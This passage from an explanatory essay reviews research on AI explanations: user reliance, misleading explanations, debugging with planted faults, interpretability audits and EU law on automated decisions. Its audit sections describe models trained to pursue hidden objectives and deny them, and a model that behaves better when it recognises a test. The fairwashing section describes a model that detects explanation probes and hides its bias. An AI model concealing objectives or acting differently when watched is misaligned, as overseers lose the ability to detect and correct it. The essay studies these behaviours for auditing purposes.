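Researchers have not agreed on these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) finds three main views of how to assess reliance, and little research on which of them is valid across fields. One scheme classes a user's switch from a wrong answer to the model's right one as "correct AI reliance", while another classes it as "beneficial over-reliance". Raw counts of how users responded to right and wrong advice are easier to compare across studies than these labels.

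### Explanations that persuade without informing

Many early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in these studies the model alone would have done better than people using its help. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. Even an explanation with no useful content would have raised people's accuracy if it made them agree with the model more often.

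Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. After screening, each group had about 100 people. Some groups saw only the model's answer and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

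On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%. Seeing the model's answer and confidence figure raised this to 89%, which was better than either people or the model alone. People who also saw an explanation of the answer scored 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations did not significantly improve scores on the other two tasks either, even when a person had written them.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Averaging hides these opposite effects. On the book reviews, explanations slightly improved accuracy even when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes themselves and learned to rely on the model less.

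Explanations may also have had little to add because people who saw only the confidence figure already knew roughly where to be careful. When Bansal and colleagues split each set of 50 reviews at the model's median confidence, seven of the model's eight mistakes fell in the less confident half.

Participants' opinions were again a poor indicator of whether the explanations helped. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the best human-written explanations found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence figure, but the first group did not make significantly better decisions.

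Schemmer and colleagues got a more favourable result with 200 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Half the participants saw the words that LIME identified as important for the model's answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the model was right on exactly half. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% with explanations and 29.6% without, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 69.5% with explanations and 71.9% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Schemmer and colleagues infer that explanations did more than make people follow the model. They may be right, but an experiment of this size could have missed a real fall in self-reliance. Even with explanations, people's final answers were not significantly better than their first ones.

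In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that showed similar known cases led people to accept more of the model's right answers than feature attributions did. But people who saw these cases also gave up more of their own right answers than people who saw no explanation. A single score for reliance would not have shown both effects.

Measured appropriate reliance can also rise because explanations persuade people to accept more advice, even if they don't help people judge it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice that drew on several kinds of input, presented either as one recommendation or broken down by input. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points for the single recommendation and 3.8 for the breakdown. But people overrode 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without, so there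 was no sign that explanations helped them recognise mistakes.

An explanation can raise people's accuracy without making them better at telling good advice from bad. If it makes them 5 percentage points more likely to follow each answer, right or wrong, and the model is right on 80 of 100 cases, they will follow four more right answers and one more wrong one. Their accuracy will rise by three points.

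The evidence that explanations help users is weak. For explanations that show which factors mattered in a single case, Schemmer and colleagues list two studies that found positive effects on reliance, two that found negative effects and one that found no effect. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, that found no significant difference between decisions made with and without explanations.

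More generally, people and AI together tend to do worse than the better of the two alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments and found an average loss of 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combining the two helped when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update as new studies appear, puts the average loss at 0.35 standard deviations (0.18 to 0.52). The two intervals overlap, so the larger estimate isn't evidence that the problem is growing. Neither average isolates the effect of explanations, but both show that people seldom achieve the kind of result in the last column of the 100-case table.

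### Making people think before they see the advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely examine individual explanations. They thought people instead form a general impression of a system's competence, and take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of it. To counter this, they borrowed a technique from medicine called cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick judgement with something like a checklist or a compulsory pause.

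The analysis covered 199 online participants who looked at photographs of meals. In each meal, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave the expected change in carbohydrates and flavour, but it chose the wrong ingredient to replace in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to remove.

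| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing steps reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%. But on meals where the AI's suggestion was wrong, people with a forcing step still did much worse than people who had no AI. The forcing steps hardly changed overall accuracy, which suggests that people also benefited less from the AI's correct suggestions.

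Schemmer and colleagues list this study among those in which explanations harmed reliance. But everyone who saw the AI's suggestions also saw explanations, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the suggestions.

The more people trusted and liked a system, the worse they tended to do on the meals it got wrong. If a lender let its loan officers vote on how to display the model's advice, they might therefore choose the design that misled them most.

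Buçinca and colleagues also report that people who enjoy mental effort benefited more from the forcing steps on the full task, which required both the right ingredient and its best replacement. On the meals that the AI got wrong, the two groups improved by similar amounts at identifying the ingredient, 21 points for those who enjoy mental effort and 17 for the rest.

### Explanations that hide what the model does

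In the experiments described so far, any harm from explanations was accidental. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, studied explanations built to mislead. They showed that an explanation can closely match a black box's outputs and still fail to reflect its biases. They then used such explanations in a study to lead experts in the relevant field to trust a model they should not have trusted.

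For example, a hypothetical lender's model refuses everyone from one district, where most residents belong to an ethnic minority, and approves everyone else. Of its 100 applicants, 20 live in the district, and 18 of those have a debt ratio above 45%. Only one of the other 80 does. The lender publishes the explanation "we refuse applicants whose debt ratio is above 45%". This rule matches the model's decisions for 18 applicants from the district and 79 from elsewhere, so it reproduces 97% of the decisions without mentioning the district.

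This is fairwashing, the use of an explanation to make an unfair model look fair. The debt rule is plausible and matches the lender's decisions very accurately, but it is unfaithful because debt plays no part in those decisions. The rule also fails Jacovi and Miller's test. If the lender stopped discriminating and really did decide by debt ratio, the published explanation would stay the same, and so would the trust of anyone who relied on it.

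An auditor could expose this lender by resubmitting an application with only the address changed. The three applicants the debt rule gets wrong are also evidence. The lender refused two residents of the district with modest debts and approved one heavily indebted outsider. People who see only the 97% summary figure may ignore these cases.

A dishonest owner could go further and tamper with the model. LIME gathers information about a model by running it on artificial variations of a case. If the model could detect these variations, it could apply the debt rule to them and the district rule to real applicants. LIME's explanation would then accurately describe how the model handles the variations, but not how it handles real applicants.

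### When explanations have helped

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against what they stand to gain, so over-reliance is not an unavoidable human bias. Suppose a correct decision earns a bonus of one euro and the AI is wrong in 20% of cases. A check that catches every mistake is then worth 20 cents on average, and people will skip it if they feel the effort isn't worth that much. An explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

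In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people followed the AI's wrong answers, as in earlier research. In harder mazes, people who received explanations followed fewer wrong answers than people who received only the answer. The benefit was larger when the explanation took less effort to understand. People also followed fewer wrong answers when they were paid more for correct answers. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand and on explanations for harder mazes.

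This account fits many of the disappointing results. To check a written argument about a passage of text, a reader has to read the passage, which is most of the work of answering the question. Vasconcelos and colleagues think earlier experiments concentrated on tasks like this, where checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task alone.

It also means that people would be least likely to check the models that make mistakes least often, even where a single mistake is serious. If the AI in the example were wrong in only 2% of cases, a perfect check would be worth two cents, and hardly anyone would do one.

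Anyone can check a proposed route through a maze by tracing it to see whether it reaches the exit, but a language model's answers are often harder to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) first asked people to think aloud as they used a language model's answers, then tested the findings in a controlled experiment. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including the wrong ones, but inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance on wrong answers. A reader can notice that two statements conflict without knowing which is false, but gets no such warning when a wrong explanation is consistent.

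Links to sources worked better than explanations in that experiment, increasing reliance on right answers and reducing it on wrong ones. Unlike the model's own explanation, a source lets the reader check the answer against something outside the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* similarly found that people who based their decisions on the AI's explanations reported relying on the AI more, while people who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may be more inclined to look at evidence.

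Even an explanation that only persuades could help people who trust a good model too little. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations only when the user's trust is low, in the hope of reducing under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance. This depends on detecting when trust is low, and on the user's doubts being wrong more often than not.

An explanation that names Ana's 50-point penalty would let the loan officer quickly check whether she deserves it. The officer could spend a few minutes on her employment history, which contains facts the model never had, to see whether her short time in the job is a warning sign. But if the officer knows nothing about Ana beyond the three figures the model used, even a perfect explanation of the penalty wouldn't help the officer judge whether she deserves it.

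## Testing whether developers can find and fix faults

Developers can change a model, while a loan officer can only follow or override it. Developers also seem to use explanations most. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and most of them struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs. The others described tools already in use, most commonly feature attribution, usually with Shapley values. The typical reader of these explanations was an engineer checking before release whether the factors behind a model's outputs made sense.

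Bhatt and colleagues list eight such uses. Engineers received the explanations in five of them, and loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators in the other three. None of the explanations went to the people affected by the decisions. One reason was that explanations often disagreed with what experts in the field believed, partly because the models had picked up accidental correlations. Companies are reluctant to send customers such explanations, but one may be an engineer's first sign of a fault.

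The interviews are several years old, and most of the organisations with tools in use belonged to one industry partnership, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. All eight organisations listed judged their explanations by a formal property, such as whether the shares add up to the model's output. None compared the faults engineers found with and without the tool.

### The asthma rule

Lipton's pneumonia example describes the best-known fault that a readable model has exposed. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat those at low risk at home. A neural network predicted best. Another model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma in the records had died less often because hospitals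 treated them more aggressively.

The researchers decided against using the network on patients. It had learned from the same records, so it might contain the same rule, or others nobody had thought of. Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) with a generalised additive model, which adds up separate terms for individual factors and some pairs of factors. Asthma had its own term, so doctors could see its effect and a developer could remove or correct that term without changing the others.

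An accuracy test would not have found this fault. The test records came from the same hospitals, where patients with asthma had also received intensive care and survived, so the false rule improved the model's score. Finding the fault required both a readable model and the doctors' knowledge.

The case shows that a readable model can expose a serious fault, but not how often that happens. Nobody knows how many other faults the same doctors missed while reading the model, and no second group of doctors looked for faults without it.

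### Planting a fault

Researchers can get both pieces of information by planting the fault themselves. They build a model with a known defect, give some people the explanation tool and others only the model's outputs, and compare how many in each group find the defect. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two versions of the task. In the first, people examine one faulty model, say what is wrong with its reasoning and decide whether they would trust it. In the second, they choose between two models that perform about equally well, one of which is faulty. The first version also needs to show some people a sound model, because otherwise a person who distrusts every model would get a perfect score.

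Suppose the lender tests its developers by secretly adding a rule to the loan model that gives 60 extra points to anyone who applies on paper. Ana applied online and scored 270. If she had applied on paper with the same income, job and debts, she would have scored 330 and got the loan.

Before the test, the lender has to confirm that the fault really affects decisions. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, use a measure for this. A spurious signal is a part of the input that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no meaningful connection with the task. The measure starts from inputs that lack the signal and that the model does not put in the class the signal favours:

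$$\text{spurious score} = \frac{\text{number that move into the favoured class when the signal is added}}{\text{number of such inputs}}$$

If 90 of 100 refused online applicants scored at least 270, switching to paper would get those 90 approved, and the spurious score would be 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as faulty if its spurious score was above 0.85 and as sound if it was below 0.1.

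A developer who doesn't know about the rule calculates Shapley values for a hundred online refusals, using a typical online applicant as the baseline. The type of form gets a value of zero in every case. These attributions are accurate, because the form played no part in those refusals, but they don't reveal the fault. A developer who already suspected the form could compare a paper application with an online one and would see the 60 points immediately.

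### Attribution methods and planted faults

An explanation cannot help anyone debug a model if it stays the same when the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether heat maps meet this minimum requirement. The researchers replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so the heat maps ought to change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed the same however much of the network the researchers randomized.

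A second test used a new network trained on images whose labels had been shuffled. Such a network can memorise its training images, but it does no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as it would for a network that could read digits. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model, produces very similar pictures.

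Randomizing the network's weights changed which pixels two other methods, Integrated Gradients and gradient-times-input, marked as evidence for or against a class. But the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible in their maps, so an engineer judging by eye could have mistaken them for real explanations. A method can also pass these tests and still fail to reveal a particular fault.

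*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) asked 54 participants to assess dog-breed classifiers in five conditions, showing them the classifiers' predictions and heat maps. Participants failed to identify the defective models from the maps and relied mainly on whether the predicted breeds were right.

In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues also distinguished faults that the developer suspects from faults that the developer does not. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They inserted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background into the training images of one class. In the bone-age data, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children before puberty, and the network learned to use it.

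When the researchers gave the faulty bone-age network an image with the tag, the heat maps highlighted the tag. Their visual similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the maps for a sound network that ignored the tag still scored from 0.46 to 0.61, so a developer could easily have wrongly concluded that it used the tag too. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

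Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps from the faulty and sound networks on images without the tag, since a developer unaware of the tag would probably be looking at such images. They conclude that the maps did not reveal the fault. But for three of the four methods, the two sets of maps were only weakly similar, at about 0.3 to 0.4. Still, a developer normally has no sound copy of the network to compare against, and a difference on untagged images would not show that a tag was the cause.

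Two hundred people then rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, TCAV scores, the training images that most influenced an output, or no explanation. TCAV measures how much a chosen concept matters to a class. The table gives the median ratings.

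| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues call the methods ineffective for faults the user does not know about. That is fair if the aim is to keep a bad model out of use, since a median rating of 3 is neutral. But SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered people's ratings of the faulty model by a point without lowering their ratings of the sound one, so these two explanations carried some information. People shown the training images were equally lukewarm about both models.

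TCAV tests only the concepts that someone chooses, a limitation the ratings do not show. In Adebayo and colleagues' other experiments, it gave no sign of a spurious signal that was not among those concepts. They therefore advise on how to confirm a suspected signal. For heat maps, they recommend using images that contain the signal and explaining the class it favours.

### Searching a language model for a hidden objective

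A fault in a language model may be a tendency that appears only in certain conversations, and the model may deny having it. Marks and colleagues (2025) planted such a fault in a model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second model that scores their answers. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of these flaws and conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to produce whatever reward models score highly, even where users would not want it.

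Four teams who knew nothing about the objective tried to find it. The three that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders to examine the model's internal features. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some of the teams had used interpretability tools productively.

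The exercise can't support much more than that. No team had the weights without the training data, so we can't tell how much the teams learned from the model's internals and how much from reading the documents that had created the fault. There were also only one model, one fault and four teams, so the skill of a single team could have determined the result.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a much larger scale, with an AI agent in place of the human teams. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, either by only showing them evasive answers to imitate or, in a stronger version, by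 also penalising confessions. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could always talk to the model under investigation, and in each condition it received one additional tool. After a fixed amount of work it listed ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them was right. It performed 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| Additional tool | Successful audits |
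|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model that writes many prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with the helper | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. They get the model to produce text in situations where it has had less training to hide its behaviour. Without the helper, they were no better than ordinary conversation, so a large part of the benefit came from trying many different prompts.

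Tools that read or alter a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model. The model in the exercise with the four teams had also learned from invented documents, so it may have been an easier target. This may explain part of the difference between the two sets of results.

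A tool could also help with one behaviour and hinder another. The auditor recognised a model's habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 audits with the conversation records, compared with 17 without them. The same records reduced the auditor's successes from 60 to 37 when the behaviour was a planted concern with animal welfare. A developer who does not yet know what the fault is therefore can't choose the tool suited to finding it.

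Some tools gave the auditor accurate clues that did not lead to a correct guess. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor used a tool too little, could not tell the important parts of its output from the noise, or failed to form a hypothesis from the evidence. Scoring a tool only by the accuracy of its output does not reveal this problem, just as erasure tests on pixels did not show which heat maps would help people.

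The comparison is somewhat unfair to the internal tools. For example, the sparse autoencoder worked on 50 general-purpose prompts, while the helper wrote new prompts that could follow up the auditor's hints. Experienced engineers, or a stronger model than Haiku, might also get more out of internal evidence. All these faults are also artificial, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that results on planted behaviours can vary greatly with how the researchers trained the model. They add that it is unclear whether a tool that finds planted faults will also find faults that arise by themselves.

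### Repairing the fault

Developers need to fix faults as well as find them. Suppose repayment records show that applicants with a short time in the job become risky only when their debt ratio is above 40%, so the 35% threshold in the loan model's 50-point rule is too strict. The developer could delete the rule or raise its threshold to 40%.

| Applicant, two years in the job | Now | Rule deleted | Threshold at 40% |
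|---|---|---|---|
| 33,000 euros, 37% debt | 291, refused | 341, approved | 341, approved |
| 35,000 euros, 42% debt | 284, refused | 334, approved | 284, refused |

Both repairs correct the unjustified refusal of the first applicant, but deleting the rule also means approving the second applicant, who is a bad risk according to the records. The two repairs would score equally on a test that covered only the original fault.

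Language models have no such threshold to edit, but developers can try to change a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal features, which researchers call steering. Amodei describes a demonstration in which Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering would be very useful for repairs if it worked reliably and didn't change the model's other behaviour.

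Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with the ordinary ways of changing a model. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and tried to make the models work each concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluent writing. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

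$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{concept}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{instruction}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{fluency}}}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5. If any of the three scores is 0, the overall score is 0, so a method cannot succeed by producing fluent text about bridges that ignores the instruction.

The paper also tested how well each method recognises a concept in a text, which is closer to finding a fault than to repairing it. The detection score is roughly the chance that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so random guessing scores 0.5.

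| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: telling the model what to do | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA: retraining a small add-on to the network | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1: learning one internal direction per concept for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |

Difference in means is a very simple method that averages the model's internal activity over texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average over texts that don't. It detected concepts slightly better than prompting did, and far better than the sparse autoencoders. Even a method that only counts the words in the text scored 0.914 at detection. The methods that were good at detection were often poor at steering, so a developer who can locate a concept inside a model can't necessarily control it.

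Wu and colleagues attribute part of the autoencoders' failure to the labels on their features. Other language models had written these labels, and many described particular words when the feature may have represented something more general. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this explanation in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled features by matching them with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and chose the best matches. With these features, sparse autoencoders steered about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but not as well as prompting.

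This is good evidence that the earlier test underestimated sparse autoencoders. It is weaker evidence that they would help developers fix faults, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches from each collection of posts. A developer has to change the behaviour that is at fault, whether or not a clean feature for it exists. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, and Wu and colleagues found that every steering method they tested made the model follow instructions less well as they increased its strength. Jørgensen and Hansen think steering is more useful in research than in products, for example to confirm that a feature has the effect its label describes.

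Jørgensen and Hansen note that prompting has an advantage in these tests because developers train the models to follow prompts. This matters little to a developer who only wants the best result, but it matters more where users may try to get around the repair, because they can often persuade a model to ignore its instructions. Neither study tested whether steering would withstand such attempts better.

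### Explanations that change a decision

Orgad and colleagues want comparisons of this kind across the whole field. They call interpretability work actionable if it leads people to make decisions outside interpretability research that they would not otherwise have made. They rate such work by how precisely it specifies the action and how well the benefit has been tested. A claim that work "could inform safety research" rates low on both. In one of their better examples, robotics researchers estimated how each training demonstration had affected a robot's performance, removed the harmful ones, and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data.

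They give figures to support their complaint that such work is rare. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submissions had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough. They also report an earlier study of citations, which found that other researchers mostly cite interpretability papers for their ideas and seldom credit them with a change to a model's training or design.

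Orgad and colleagues ask whether a method that modifies a model beats prompting or fine-tuning, whether the result carries over to other models and settings, and whether the model's unrelated abilities survive. Most of the methods in *AxBench* do not beat prompting or fine-tuning. The loan model's second applicant is a small example of the question about unrelated abilities.

System cards, the documents AI companies publish with new models, are an obvious place to look for decisions that interpretability has changed. Orgad and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of work with a concrete and tested use, because the company analysed the model's internal activity as part of a safety audit. Researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to recognising a test, and in some scenarios the model then behaved worse. This useful finding means that ordinary test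 results had made the model look somewhat better than it was. Anthropic still released the model. By Orgad and colleagues' own definition, the analysis was actionable only if it led someone at the company to make a different decision, for example about further training, and a description of the analysis cannot establish that.

### How much of a model to understand

Amodei has the much larger ambition of a check, like a medical scan, that would very probably find a model's tendencies to deceive or seek power, along with many other problems. Developers would scan a model, train it further to fix the problems they found, and scan it again. In 2025 he expected interpretability to reach this point within five to ten years, and set Anthropic the goal of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

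His main argument is that developers can look for most faults by watching what a model does, but a deceptive model would behave well while they watched. He compares looking for deception this way to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may reveal something but is obviously unreliable. Evidence from inside the model would not depend on its cooperation.

It is harder to say how close the field has come. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, and he believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. By those figures, the researchers had mapped at most about 3% of the model's concepts.

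Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that a large model's mechanism can be fully mapped. The model's behaviour comes from a vast number of small interactions, and there may be no description of the mechanism that is both accurate and short enough for a person to grasp. They would rather work from the top down, studying and controlling broad patterns of activity, as scientists do with other complex systems.

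This is a strong objection to complete understanding, but a developer can find a particular fault, and learn something definite from it, without understanding the whole model. The doctors who noticed the asthma rule didn't need a complete account of the model, just as a radiologist can see a tumour on a scan without understanding every cell. The objection is stronger against a promise that a model is free of deception, because a developer who has found no bad features in 3% of the model has learned very little about the rest.

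*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* is a reply to views like Amodei's by a researcher who used to share them. It argues that neither internal nor behavioural methods will be highly reliable. The author thinks people have demanded rigour of behavioural tests but not of interpretability. The post recommends combining interpretability with other safeguards, which could include traps that tempt a model to reveal its intentions and extra training to make it more forthcoming.

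An interpretability tool with a modest success rate could be worth having if it finds faults that other tests miss. Suppose behavioural tests catch 70% of serious faults and an interpretability tool catches 50%. If their failures are independent, together they miss 0.3 × 0.5, or 15%. If the tool catches only faults that the behavioural tests also catch, together they still miss 30%. Ranking tools by average success does not reveal this difference.

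Nanda and colleagues (2025) have argued for a similar change of direction within mechanistic interpretability. As Orgad and colleagues summarise it, this pragmatic approach starts from a specific problem instead of trying to reverse-engineer the whole model, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are smaller tests that stand in for the real problem. Researchers can then discard a bad method quickly, but a poorly chosen proxy can mislead them. Several tools in *AuditBench* did well when Sheshadri and colleagues scored their output alone but did not help the auditor, so a proxy for debugging should include whoever does the debugging.

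The researcher David Bau defended exploratory work in 2025, arguing that nobody can yet tell which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues give some evidence that supports him. Research on how language models store facts had no immediate application, but it led to methods for editing those facts. The discovery of induction heads, components that help a model continue patterns from earlier in a text, influenced the design of Mamba, a later type of network. But such cases are easy to pick out afterwards, and we can't tell from them how many other discoveries led nowhere.

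Orgad and colleagues would let exploratory research continue, and say that only some work needs an immediate use. So their disagreement with Bau is mostly about what reviewers and funders should reward. It does not change the standard for someone who already claims to have a debugging tool. That person can test the tool by planting a fault in a model, giving the tool to some developers and not to others, and counting how many in each group repair the model without breaking something else.

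## Finding out what European law requires

Ana can't run a tool to get an explanation, as a developer can. She has to ask the lender, which has already turned down her application and has little reason to answer unless the law requires it to. Two European Union laws might require an answer. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs what organisations do with personal data. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes duties on the people who build and use AI systems, and these are heavier for uses classed as high-risk.

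Most of the GDPR's duties to explain depend on Article 22, which covers "solely automated" decisions, those made about a person without meaningful human involvement. The lender therefore can't work out what it must explain to Ana until it knows whether a person was meaningfully involved in refusing her.

### Who or what takes the decision

Article 22 applies to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. If software compares Ana's 270 points with the threshold of 330 and emails her the refusal, the decision is solely automated. It would still count as solely automated if an officer confirmed every refusal with a click. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities issued in 2017 and revised in 2018 require a reviewer who has the authority and competence to change the result. PPC Land, a trade publication,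 reports that a 2025 draft from the Dutch data protection authority also requires reviewers to change the result when a case warrants it.

A dispute between Uber and some of its drivers tested how much human review is enough to keep a decision from counting as automated. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber told the drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud, but had no personal contact with them. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this review little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

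A lender could end up with symbolic review by accident. In the earlier example of 100 cases, users who saw the persuasive explanation agreed with the model every time. Loan officers who behaved like that would never use their authority to overrule the model, which would weaken the lender's claim that a person decides. Perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the review was symbolic, since the officers might have examined every case and found nothing to correct, but the lender would need records of what they looked at to show that.

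Lenders often refuse loans because of a score that another company calculated. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and supplies the figures to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan because of a poor score, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

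In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, rejected that argument in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company might have to explain anything, because the agency could say it had made no decision and the lender would not have seen the calculation.

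The Court gave no numerical threshold for "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. Suppose Ana's lender bought its scores from an agency, and 1,000 applicants scored below 330. If the officers approved 10 of them, the case would look like SCHUFA's. If they approved 300 after looking into people's employment histories, the agency could fairly argue that the lender was making the decisions. The agency's legal duties depend on which of these is true, but it would have to ask the lender to find out.

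### Which decisions are significant, and when automation is allowed

Refusing a loan is significant enough for Article 22. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. (Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before a law's articles. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but recitals create no rights of their own.) The sum can be small. In an Austrian case about a phone contract for €10 a month, the Court of Justice answered on the basis that Article 22 applied. According to PPC Land, choosing which advertisement someone sees usually falls outside Article 22.

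In the SCHUFA judgment, the Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so people don't have to object before it protects them. An organisation may automate a significant decision only if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

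"Necessary" is a demanding standard. Under the authorities' guidelines, the test is whether a less intrusive method would work. A lender that receives thousands of online applications a day can argue that its staff could not read them all, but that argument would be hard to make with ten a day. If none of the exceptions applies, automating the decision is unlawful, however well the lender explains it.

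### Information before the decision and on request

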